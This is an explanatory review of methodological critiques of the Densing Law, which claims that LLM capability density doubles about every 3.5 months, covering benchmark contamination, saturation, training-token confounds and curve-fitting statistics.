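# Methodological critiques of the Densing Law: benchmarks, contamination and extrapolation

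## What the Densing Law claims and how its authors measured it

The Densing Law is an empirical claim about the efficiency of large language models. According to the law, the number of parameters that the most efficient openly available models need for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. Xiao, Cai and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest proposed it in a December 2024 preprint, *Densing Law of LLMs*. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version as a cover article in November 2025. The name alludes to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of circuits on a chip of a given area grows exponentially.

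A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts how a text continues. Researchers usually measure its size by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, which now number in the billions (B). Training adjusts these parameters over a corpus of text, whose length engineers count in tokens (words or fragments of words). The loss measures the remaining error, and is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. Loss falls in a regular way as models and corpora grow, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A common form is L = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E an error that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. DeepMind fitted such a formula in 2022 by training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16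 billion parameters, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026).

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer enlarges a model and leaves the recipe alone. Xiao and colleagues wanted to compare the recipes. They start from a family of reference models, all built in the same way, and estimate the curve S = f(N) that links the number of parameters to the score on a set of tests. For any other model M they read the curve backwards and ask how many parameters a reference model would need to reach M's score. The answer is M's effective parameter size. Dividing it by the number of parameters M really has gives the capability density (the preprint mostly says "capacity density"):

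ρ(M) = f⁻¹(S_M) / N_M

A model with a density of 2 performs like a reference model twice its size. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition, so density is always relative to that family of models. The authors say that nobody can yet measure the absolute capability of a language model, so they offer a relative measure instead.

The measure assumes that models of different sizes should have the same density if they are made by the same process and fully trained, which Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, describes as the core hypothesis. Without this assumption, a density of 3 in a model of 4 billion parameters would be little evidence of what developers could achieve at 70 billion. The popular summary of the law, that a model with half the parameters will soon match today's best model, depends on the same assumption because the best-performing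 model need not be the densest.

### From a test score to an effective size

Xiao and colleagues estimate f in two steps, from model size to loss and then from loss to score. They don't fit a curve directly to the scores of reference models of many sizes because large models are expensive to train and small ones do little better than guess on serious tests. Such a curve would be flat over the sizes the researchers can afford.

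For the first step they trained small models of six sizes, the smallest with 5 million parameters and the largest with 828 million (0.005B to 0.8B). The training text came from the corpus of MiniCPM-3-4B, a compact model from the authors' own circle, and the amounts ran from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. To the resulting losses they fitted

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

which is the scaling law above without the separate term E. The loss in question is a conditional one, −log P(answer | instruction): it covers only the answer to a test question and leaves out the wording of the question. Since the bare answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and the loss on a single token is unstable, the authors had OpenAI's GPT-4o write out reasoning steps for every test item. They then measured how probable each model found the reasoning together with the answer.

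The second step needs models good enough to earn real scores. Here the authors used the MiniCPM-3 family, including checkpoints saved partway through training, with sizes from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

At high loss the curve flattens near the score of random guessing, d, and at low loss near the ceiling, c + d. The midpoint is at loss l, and γ, which sets the steepness, must be negative because scores fall as loss rises. As a check, the authors fitted the curve only on models below 4 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions, and they report that the predictions came out well. This is a real test of the second step, though both large models belong to the same family as the small ones.

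What remains is to run both formulas in reverse. The loss depends on N and on D, so a given loss does not determine a size until D has a value. The authors fix it at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens, and the effective size becomes the size of a reference model trained on that much text:

L̂(S) = l − (1/γ) · ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂(S) = ((L̂(S) − bD₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model with 3 billion parameters answers 60 percent of a test correctly. If the sigmoid runs from 20 percent, the score from pure guessing, to 100 percent, with its midpoint at a loss of 0.5, then a score of 60 percent is exactly halfway up and corresponds to a loss of 0.5. If the data term bD₀^(−β) accounts for 0.1 of this loss, the size term must account for the other 0.4. If the size term is 1.2/√N, with N in billions, then N is 9. The model's effective size is therefore 9 billion parameters, and its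 density is 9/3 = 3. An older model that needed 90 billion parameters for the same score would have a density of 9/90 = 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the number of tokens either model was trained on.

### The models and the trend

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 widely used open models. The series begins with Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, because most earlier open models could not earn meaningful scores on the chosen tests. It also includes later Llama models and the Falcon, MPT, Phi, Mistral, StableLM, TinyLlama, Gemma and MiniCPM families. The researchers preferred scores published in developers' technical reports to new measurements. They used five common benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers: MMLU, BBH, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. The models saw three to five worked examples before each question on every benchmark except HumanEval.

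Llama-1 has a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both released in 2024, reach about 3, a rise of more than thirtyfold in roughly a year and a half. The authors attribute most of the rise to more and better training data. A higher-scoring model is not always denser. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models of its day, but several smaller models were denser.

The law concerns only the leaders. At each date the authors take the highest density that any model had reached so far, and to this envelope they fit

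ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

with t in days since the release of Llama-1. A straight line for the logarithm means exponential growth for the density itself, with a doubling time of ln 2 / A. The preprint gives A as about 0.007 and the doubling time as about 3.3 months.

Tsinghua University reports that the journal version covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The estimate barely changed from the earlier 3.3 months when the authors added 22 models and more recent releases, which counts in its favour. It is not an independent replication, because the same group applied the same kind of measure and the two samples start at the same point. *Condensing Law of Security Information* still cites the older figures of 29 models and 3.3 months. It also describes density in terms of the smallest model that reaches the same error after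 distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), although the Densing Law's definition of density does not involve distillation.

To make the trend concrete, Xiao and colleagues compare two models. Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, appeared on September 27, 2023. MiniCPM-1-2.4B followed on February 1, 2024, with about 35 percent as many parameters and, they write, comparable or even superior performance. The technical report on the smaller model, *MiniCPM* (2024), has scores for both on all five benchmarks:

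| Benchmark | What it tests | MiniCPM-1-2.4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across academic subjects | 53.5 | 62.7 |
| BBH | Difficult logical reasoning | 36.9 | 41.1 |
| MATH | Mathematical problems | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 50.0 | 27.4 |
| MBPP | Basic programming tasks | 47.3 | 45.2 |

The smaller model scores lower than Mistral-7B on knowledge and logic but higher on mathematics and code. Its simple average across the five tests is higher, 39.6 to 36.3, but without HumanEval Mistral-7B would lead, 38.5 to 37.0. "Comparable" is a fair description, though the two models are good at different things. The parameter count of 2.4 billion also excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and add another 0.3 billion.

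MiniCPM is the authors' own product line. OpenBMB, which publishes the models, is a joint foundation of Tsinghua's language-processing laboratory and ModelBest, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model ...* (2026). So the group that proposed the law supplied the reference models, the models used for the loss-to-score curve, and one of the densest models in the sample. This makes an outside replication more valuable, though it is not evidence that the result is biased.

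### Why the authors trust the measure, and where they hesitate

Xiao and colleagues justify measuring density by arguing that companies now spend more on running their models than on training them, and that many want models that fit on a phone. Ranking models by score alone favours the largest ones. Density favours models that reach the same score with fewer parameters, and it allows comparisons between models of very different sizes.

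"Densing Law of LLMs" also argues that if equal performance needs ever fewer parameters, the price of using a model should fall exponentially, and reports that it has. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in December 2022, while in August 2024 Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, which performed better, cost $0.075, about 267 times less. Prices fell faster than density rose, which the paper attributes to better software for running the models. Price data therefore support the law only indirectly, because they mix several kinds of progress. The paper also combines the law with an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, and calculates that the effective size of the largest model a buyer can run at a fixed chip price doubles every 88 days.

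Measured on MMLU alone, density grew about 50 percent faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 than before it. The authors attribute this to the investment that followed and the spread of good small models on which others could build. Among the models they examined that developers had made by pruning or distilling larger ones, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. The others were less dense, possibly because they had not been trained enough after compression. The authors advise developers to stop focusing on size, since a cheaper equivalent of any new model is likely to arrive within months.

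All these measurements concern base models, which have been pretrained but not yet instruction-tuned, or taught to follow requests. Xiao and colleagues give several reasons for the restriction. Instruction tuning introduces differences, such as the quality of the human annotators' work, that have little to do with the underlying model, and there is no settled scaling law for tuned models. The tuning data may also resemble the test questions and so inflate the score. Xiao and colleagues concede that testing only base models does not keep such data out, because many developers now mix it into pretraining. For example, *MiniCPM*, which describes the group's own models, lists a fine-tuning stage as part of base-model training.

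Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold "for a considerable period". They argue that better models bring large benefits to industry, and that these benefits attract the money and talent that produce further gains in density. They add that sufficiently advanced AI systems might one day do the research themselves and speed up the growth. This economic argument gives a reason to expect continued effort, but it includes no estimate of how much ability a parameter can hold. Their expectation also depends on replacing the benchmarks regularly, because models will soon do well on the existing ones.

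In the preprint, the authors acknowledge several weaknesses. Their five benchmarks cover only part of what models can do. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, and some developers over-optimise their models for the benchmarks, which inflates the scores, so the authors plan to use newly written tests. They note in a footnote on the first page that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Finally, a parameter count does not reflect how long a model reasons before it answers, so for models that reason at length the authors would rather compare the computation spent on an answer.

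Few published criticisms address the law by name. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) accepts it for reasoning and similar skills but denies that it extends to factual knowledge, where he finds no improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a forum post mostly about Li's paper, Sturgeon and Chan (2026) object to how the law was measured. They criticize the tiny in-house reference models, the lack of controls for obvious confounders, the statistics, and the decision to count parameters when the trend may come from the increasing computing power used on small models.

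## Do the benchmark scores measure capability?

Density is calculated from benchmark scores, so anything that raises scores without raising ability also distorts the Densing Law's trend. Contamination, where test questions or close equivalents were in a model's training data, makes density estimates too high. Benchmark-targeted training has the same effect but is harder to object to, because the developer trains on material that resembles the test's tasks without copying its questions. Saturation, where scores are so near the ceiling that they barely separate the models, mostly makes the estimates unstable.

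Xiao and colleagues relied mostly on scores published by the models' developers, who have an obvious interest in good results. The researchers concede that testing only base models does not solve this problem, and they leave the resulting inaccuracy for future work without estimating its size. Most of the evidence on its size comes from general research on evaluation that is not about the Densing Law.

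### Scores near the ceiling

The effect of saturation follows from the authors' own formulas. Differentiating the two inverse formulas gives the relative change in effective size for a small change in score:

d ln N̂ / dS = c / (α · |γ| · (L̂ − bD₀^(−β)) · (S − d) · (c + d − S))

The last factor, c + d − S, is the distance between the score and the ceiling. The factor L̂ − bD₀^(−β) is the part of the loss that a larger model could still remove. Both shrink as the score rises, so each further point adds a larger percentage to the effective size. The earlier hypothetical model, with a score of 60 percent and an effective size of 9 billion parameters, can serve as an illustration if γ is −10:

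| Change in score | Change in effective size | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 61 | 9.0B to 9.2B | 3% |
| 80 to 81 | 17.1B to 17.9B | 5% |
| 90 to 91 | 34B to 38B | 13% |
| 95 to 96 | 86B to 129B | 50% |

The formula has no solution for scores above about 98.6 percent, because even an infinitely large reference model trained on a trillion tokens would not score that high. The constants in this example are invented, so only the pattern matters. Errors also grow near the level of guessing, where S − d is small. In this example, raising the score from 21 to 22 percent increases the effective size by 19 percent. Mistral-7B was in that region on MATH, where it scored 5 percent.

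By 2026 all five of the law's benchmarks could barely distinguish the leading models. This happened early with MMLU, on which *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 86 to 88 percent for the best models of early and mid-2024. The paper lists Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, at 84.8 percent and Qwen2.5-72B, about five times as large, at 85.3 percent. If the two are equally capable, Phi-4 is about five times as dense. On the harder test that the paper introduces, the gap between them is 3.8 points instead of half a point.

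Many of the small base models used to fit the published trend scored well below saturation. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, for example, scored 53.5 percent on MMLU. Saturation is therefore more of a problem for extending the trend with the same benchmarks than for the original fit.

### Training for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured targeted training without access to the models' training data. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Some of the models they give as examples of these practices belong to families in the Densing Law's sample. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers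 of Llama 3 and Gemma used benchmark results to choose their data mixtures.

The researchers fitted accuracy against pretraining computation, with a separate term for whether a model was new. At equal computation, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The old models improved a great deal and the new ones only a little, which left a gap of about half a point on each test, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

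A further experiment suggests that the newer models had learned the format of MMLU more than its facts. MMLU lists four answers and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead measured the probability a model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, the advantage of newer models fell from 7 points to less than one. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that normally use this continuation format, but they led by 11 to 12 points once the researchers rewrote the tests as multiple choice. Memorized questions would not explain well why the advantage depends on the format.

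The main analysis covers only one of the law's five benchmarks, MMLU, but an appendix covers BBH and the hardest level of MATH. On BBH, the newer models' advantage falls from 2.5 to 1.5 points after fine-tuning and is no longer significant. On MATH, it falls from 1.6 to 1.3 points and remains significant. The researchers suspect that their mathematics data did not resemble MATH closely enough, in which case the correction is incomplete. They did not examine the two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

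These comparisons hold computation equal, whereas density compares parameter counts at equal performance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also find that Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, closely matches Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, and that the two took similar amounts of computation to train. Parameters therefore fell almost ninefold in nine months, halving about every three months, as the Densing Law predicts. This single pair of models from one developer shows how both findings can be true. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion. Longer training explains why newer models need fewer parameters, and targeted training may explain why they look better for the same computation.

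The same adjustment would work for the Densing Law. It would require fine-tuning the reference models and all the ranked models on the same task data, then recomputing the densities.

### Test questions in the training data

Researchers have suspected for years that MATH test problems leak into training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of mathematical reasoning, says that some were probably in its models' pretraining data, because people discuss these problems online. The paper reports no clear signs of memorization and says that any leak should affect all the methods it compares in a similar way. This defence is weaker for the Densing Law, which compares models from different years and developers.

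The signs of contamination are stronger for MMLU. Zhao and colleagues found that some models, given only an MMLU question, reproduce its answer options word for word. To build a cleaner test, they collected 20,000 multiple-choice questions from the open web, reworded them, shuffled the options and kept half of the questions secret. GPT-4o's score drops from 88.0 percent on MMLU to 73.4 percent on the new test, and Qwen2.5-7B's drops about as much, from 75.4 to 61.3 percent. Small models' scores do not generally drop more than large ones', and Qwen2.5-1.5B's does not drop at all.

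Much of the drop has little to do with leaks. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions, and in about half of them they replaced one option with "None of the other choices". When they tested their changes step by step on three models, rewording and shuffling together lowered each model's score by only about 2 points. Replacing the option lowered it by another 4 to 5. But they also report that GPT-4o's score fell more when they altered MMLU's own questions in the same way, which they take as a sign of leakage.

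The losses matter to the law's trend if newer models lose more than older ones. Llama-2-7B, from 2023, loses 5.9 points and Qwen2-7B, from 2024, loses 12.4, but Qwen2-7B also started from a higher score. As a share of the margin above the 25 percent expected from guessing, the losses are similar, at 29 percent for Llama-2-7B, 27 percent for Qwen2-7B and 26 percent for Llama-3-8B. This rough calculation suggests that the test is harder for all models, and it gives no sign that contamination was growing. Gemma-2-9B, one of the densest models in the law's original sample, is an exception and loses 38 percent. Its score drops much further when the prompt contains no worked examples, so the format may explain part of its loss.

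Developers usually filter benchmark questions out of their training data by searching for matching strings of words, which misses rephrased questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searches the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for these "semantic duplicates". It finds them for just over three quarters of the programming contest problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, one of the law's five benchmarks.

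In the same study, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark often raised its score on the other half. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points while the score on a similar test hardly changed, so the researchers call the improvement shallow. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, scores rose by 7 to 9 points, but the score on HumanEval, another of the law's benchmarks, rose by almost 12. This suggests that, at least for programming, some of the effect is a real improvement in ability.

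Larger corpora contain more accidental duplicates, and corpora have grown quickly, from 1.4 trillion training tokens for Llama-1 to 15 trillion for Llama-3. Soft contamination could therefore have increased over the period the law covers, which would make the trend too steep.

Exact copies of test questions seem less harmful in small numbers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a benchmark that requires written solutions. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the whole test set. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without any, but at about 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. The gains came from memorization, since scores fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Larger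 models gained more from the same number of copies, so fewer copies may be enough to inflate the scores of models with several billion parameters.

Later training can also erase what a model has memorized. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. A model with 774 million parameters, trained on the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends, scored 15 points higher on questions it had seen four times than on unseen ones. But when a smaller model saw the questions early and then trained on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean data, even 144 repetitions had no lasting effect. In OLMo-7B, four copies raised scores by an average of 17 points, and a further 13 percent of the remaining training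 time removed 87 percent of that gain.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduced the forgetting effect. To explain why leaks can have either large or negligible effects, *The Contamination Paradox* proposes that memorization depends on how many parameters a model has and how much memorizing the test would reduce its training loss. That reduction depends on the test's share of the training data.

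For exact copies of test questions, forgetting during training favours the Densing Law. The densest models tend to be small and trained for a very long time. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio, while the largest Llama-1 was trained on about 21. If the same questions had leaked into both, the older model would probably have retained more of them, and the measured trend would understate the growth in density. However, Bordt and colleagues did not test paraphrases, and forgetting requires further training on clean data. Little time remains for that when developers mix instruction data into the last stage of pretraining, as MiniCPM's did.

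### What inflation would do to the doubling time

None of these studies gives a corrected doubling time, but simple arithmetic shows how much is at stake. From Llama-1 to MiniCPM-3-4B is 559 days, which makes 5.9 doublings at the preprint's fitted rate of 95 days each. Suppose that the oldest models' scores are not inflated at all, and that inflated scores multiply the newest models' effective size by k. Then log₂ k of the doublings are spurious, and the corrected doubling time is

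559 / (5.9 − log₂ k) days

This comes to about 114 days if k is 2, 144 if k is 4 and 194 if k is 8. k would have to be almost 60 to remove the growth entirely.

The Llama 2 models give a rough estimate of k. In Zhao and colleagues' table, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 45.3 percent on MMLU and the 70-billion-parameter model scores 68.9 percent, a gain of about 7 points per doubling in size. The 7-point advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trace to targeted training would then equal about one doubling, so k would be about 2. This estimate rests on MMLU alone, and k could be larger on other tests or as scores approach the maximum. Even so, inflated scores are much more likely to have exaggerated the speed of the trend than to have created it.

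The effect on the growth rate also depends on how much the oldest models' densities were inflated. If every model's density were inflated by the same factor, the trend line would shift up but keep its slope. If the oldest models were inflated more than the newer ones, density would have grown faster than the law implies. A one-time jump in inflation changes the estimated growth rate less as the series gets longer. Over the 26 months covered by the journal version, correcting for a twofold inflation of the newest models relative to the oldest would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 months to about 4.

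### Compression instead of questions

A model's skill at predicting text can also be measured without any test questions. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a program needs to store it with the model's help. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, turn this into a measure of efficiency:

IC = (C − NLL + b) / log₂ F

C is the average size of a token's text in bits, NLL is the number of bits left after compression, and F is the number of operations the model performs per token. The researchers choose the offset b so that models of different sizes in the same family get almost the same value. They applied the measure to 52 open models.

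Training a model to answer exam questions hardly affects its information capacity. The Seed-OSS base model with 36 billion parameters comes in two versions, with and without synthetic instruction data. The instruction data raised some benchmark scores but barely changed information capacity, which went from 0.17633 to 0.17628.

The measure also has serious weaknesses. It depends mainly on how much text the model's tokenizer packs into each token, with a correlation above 0.98, so it is a weaker indicator of what the model has learned. Rankings also change with the corpus. Among 11 model families, Llama-3 ranks third on English PDF documents and last on Chinese educational text. Some of the test corpora are public pretraining datasets, so the models may have been trained on them. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning lower the score even when they make a model more useful. The measure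 divides by the logarithm of computation, not by parameters, so it does not directly yield a density or a doubling time.

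## Do the models, the reference curve and the fit support an exponential?

Sturgeon and Chan raise objections to the Densing Law in two footnotes, covering its reference models, confounders, statistics and use of parameter counts. They offered to write a separate post on the law but did not argue the points in detail. The Densing Law preprint describes its method fully enough to test most of these objections.

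### Longer training counts as higher density

A developer can improve a small model by training it on more text, without improving the training method. This raises the model's measured density, because the calculation compares every model with reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. One reader made this objection to the law in a forum discussion of the abstract by Xiao and colleagues. The reader doubted that a larger model trained on 1 trillion tokens could easily match models trained on 18 trillion, and expected the problem to grow as training sets did.

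The coefficients of DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, Chinchilla, give an idea of the size of the effect. The research group Epoch AI later reconstructed part of the data from DeepMind's plots and refitted the formula. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* reports that DeepMind's coefficients fit these data poorly. It also finds the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow, because intervals that narrow would require hundreds of thousands of observations and DeepMind probably had about 400.

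Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens by exactly the same recipe as the reference models. The irreducible error E is then the same on both sides and cancels out. The effective size N̂ is the solution of

aN̂^(−α) + b(10¹²)^(−β) = a(7 × 10⁹)^(−α) + b(1.5 × 10¹³)^(−β)

| | 2022 coefficients | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
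| b and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Size term for 7 billion parameters | 0.1827 | 0.1815 |
| Data term for 15 trillion tokens | 0.0840 | 0.0316 |
| Data term for 1 trillion tokens | 0.1793 | 0.0850 |
| Remainder for the reference model's size term | 0.0874 | 0.1281 |
| Effective size | 61B | 19B |
| Density | 8.8 | 2.7 |

The model's method is no better than the reference family's, yet its density is 2.7 or almost 9, depending on the coefficients. By the same formulas, increasing a 7-billion-parameter model's training data from Llama-1's 1.4 trillion tokens to Llama-3's 15 trillion would alone multiply its density by 2.3 with the newer coefficients and by 6.7 with the older ones. The preprint's measured rise was about thirtyfold, so longer training might explain between a quarter and a little over half of the doublings in density. This estimate is rough, because Chinchilla's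 loss is measured on ordinary text and the Densing Law's on answers to test questions.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose steeply over the period. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 22 tokens per parameter for the largest Llama-1, 214 for Llama 3-70B and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama-3.1-405B has only 39, which fits the preprint's finding that it is less dense than several smaller models.

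The calculation fails for models trained on enough data, because even an infinitely large reference model cannot get below its own data term. With the 2022 coefficients, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3-70B, has a predicted loss of 0.167 above the irreducible error. The reference's data term is 0.179, so no reference model can match that loss, and the 70-billion-parameter model's effective size is infinite. With the newer coefficients, its effective size is about 1.5 trillion parameters and its density about 21, while the densest models the preprint names only reach about 3. Either the preprint's reference curve is less sensitive to extra tokens than these coefficients imply, or Llama 3's training recipe was weaker than the reference family's.

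The best reply to this objection is that people who pay to run a model benefit from a smaller one, however its size was reduced. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the 7-billion-parameter model in the example needs 1.7 times as much training computation as the 61-billion-parameter reference model that matches it, or 5.5 times as much as the 19-billion-parameter one. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so the smaller model makes up for its extra training after processing about 2.4 trillion tokens when compared with the 61-billion-parameter model, or 21 trillion when compared with the 19-billion-parameter one. A model may never process that many tokens unless it is widely used.

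The token objection therefore doesn't affect the law as a description of how many parameters users need, but it does undermine using density to measure better methods. Xiao and colleagues introduce density as a measure of "training quality", though they openly attribute most of its growth to larger and better training sets.

### How well the small models fix the reference curve

The gap between 19 and 61 billion parameters shows how much depends on the coefficients, and the law's own coefficients rest on a long extrapolation. The largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens. The density calculation assumes 1 trillion tokens, twenty times as many, and yields effective sizes of many billions of parameters. The paper's successful prediction for larger models tested the step from loss to score, not this extrapolation.

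The design of the small training runs adds to the uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues used six fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, so larger models also saw more text, and it is hard to tell how much of the fall in loss came from size and how much from data. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) derive a test for this problem from the spread of the ratios, with a score of 1 or more needed to pass. The scaling experiments in *MiniCPM*, with six ratios from 10 to 60, score 0.30. The Densing Law's ratios score about 0.35 on the same formula if the data exponent is Chinchilla's 0.28.

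A failing score is a warning, but the fit may still be useful. Kricheli and colleagues say that most of the failing fits only weakly determine the split between model size and training data. They trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters and compared a design that used fixed ratios of data to size with a grid that varied the two separately. The grid gave better predictions for unseen models in 97.3 percent of comparisons. On training runs published by other groups, however, grids predicted better only about half the time under the standard used for the scores above.

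Errors in the curve can change the growth rate as well as the level of density. For two record-holders of the same size,

ln(ρ₂/ρ₁) = (1/α) · ln(x₁/x₂)

where x is the part of a model's loss that remains after subtracting the reference's data term. With x held fixed, the doubling time is proportional to α. If the true α were 0.30 and the fit gave 0.34, the true doubling time would be 12 percent shorter than the published one. An error in the data term matters most for the best models, whose x is smallest. A data term that is too large makes the newest models look too dense and the trend too steep.

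"Densing Law of LLMs" suggests that developers raise density by increasing the exponent α in L = aN^(−α), which conflicts with the law's core hypothesis that density is equal at every size. If a new family of models has a larger exponent α′ and the same a, its density is N^(α′/α − 1), which depends on size. With α = 0.34 and α′ = 0.37, density would be about 6 at 1 billion parameters and 9 at 100 billion. The hypothesis would hold if better methods lowered a and left α unchanged.

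### Which models are in the sample

The preprint describes its 29 models as widely used but gives no rule for choosing them. Its list of evaluated families omits Gemma, although Gemma-2-9B is one of the densest models in its results. It names no model from Qwen, Yi or DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's table lists earlier open-weight releases from all three. These models were neither obscure nor weak. For example, Qwen2.5-7B outscores Llama-2-70B on MMLU in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

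Adding models can't lower the envelope, but it can change the slope. An unusually dense model from 2023 would flatten the trend, and one from late 2024 would steepen it. The journal version's larger sample reduces the risk that a few omissions determined the result.

The preprint's definition of density refers only to a model's actual size. It doesn't say whether that means total or active parameters in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released during the period the journal version covers, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Its density would be 18 times higher if only active parameters were counted. The total is a better guide to the memory a model needs, and the active count is a better guide to the computation per token.

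The fit also excludes all closed models, because their developers generally do not publish parameter counts. The law therefore applies only to open models, and the most efficient models inside the leading companies could lie well above the fitted line.

ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM, also has an interest in the result, because it makes small models and a measure that favours them is good publicity. When Tsinghua University announced the law, it described MiniCPM as a series of models with high capability density and mentioned the series' success on download sites.

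It is less clear which way this would bias the doubling time. If the MiniCPM-3-4B corpus used to train the reference models is unusually good, those models are strong and every other model looks less dense by comparison. That lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. An inflated score for MiniCPM-3-4B would make the trend steeper, because the model comes near the end of the original series. But Google's Gemma-2-9B had reached about the same density a little over two months earlier, so the original trend does not depend on MiniCPM-3-4B. An outside group could settle the question by repeating the calculation with a different reference family and without the MiniCPM models.

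### Fitting a line to a record

The envelope tracks the highest density so far, so it can never fall, and a line fitted to it can't slope downwards even if most new models are worse than the old ones. The envelope also tends to rise simply because more models come out. If each model's density were a random draw from an unchanging distribution, the best of 29 models would still usually beat the best of five.

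If typical quality never changed and densities were lognormally distributed, with about two thirds of models within a factor of 2.7 of the typical density, the densest of 29 models would be about 8 times as dense as a typical model, and the densest of 51 about 10 times. Chance alone could therefore account for a noticeable part of the preprint's thirtyfold rise. It explains the journal version much less well, because that version's doubling time implies a rise of about 170-fold over 26 months. Records set by chance also become rarer over time, so they produce slowing growth rather than a steady exponential.

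The preprint supports its exponential with a high R², the share of the variation in log density that a straight line accounts for. This is weak evidence because a rising line fits almost any rising series fairly well. For example, four record-setting models could appear on days 0, 60, 200 and 500, with densities of 1, 2, 3.3 and 6.7. The daily growth rate between the last two would be only a fifth of the rate between the first two, yet a straight line through the log densities would have an R² of 0.91. Successive points on an envelope are also not independent, because each depends on the earlier record, whereas ordinary significance tests assume independence.

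The number of records would be more informative. If 29 models had no trend and appeared in random order, we would expect about four to set a record, counting the first. A much larger number would be good evidence of real progress. Another option is to fit the trend to all the models and control for size and training tokens, which would also address Sturgeon and Chan's complaint about confounders.

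Xiao and colleagues give two slightly different sets of figures for their fit. On the first page of the preprint, the slope is about 0.007 per day, R² is 0.93 and the doubling time is 3.3 months. In the results section, the slope is 0.0073, R² is 0.912 and the doubling time is 95 days, or 3.1 months. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is small. Density grows about 13-fold a year by the first slope and 14-fold by the second.

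The choice of period makes a larger difference. The authors' MMLU-only series, which goes back to GPT-3 in 2020, has a slope of 0.0048 per day before ChatGPT's release and 0.0073 after it. Over two years, these slopes give gains of 33-fold and 206-fold. The main series starts with Llama-1, so it covers only the faster period. If investment drove the acceleration, as the authors think, the growth rate could change again if investment changes.

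The close agreement between the preprint and the journal version is weaker evidence of continued growth than it appears. If density had followed the preprint's line until September 2024 and then stopped rising until April 2025, a line fitted to evenly spaced points over the whole period would still give a doubling time of about four months. The published 3.5 months suggests that growth continued, but a single slope for the whole period is a poor way to detect a recent slowdown. A better test would be to fix the line using the preprint's data and see how well it predicts the densities of later models.

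### Other measured trends

A doubling time of 3.5 months is roughly an 11-fold gain per year. Other groups later found rapid progress too, though they measured different things.

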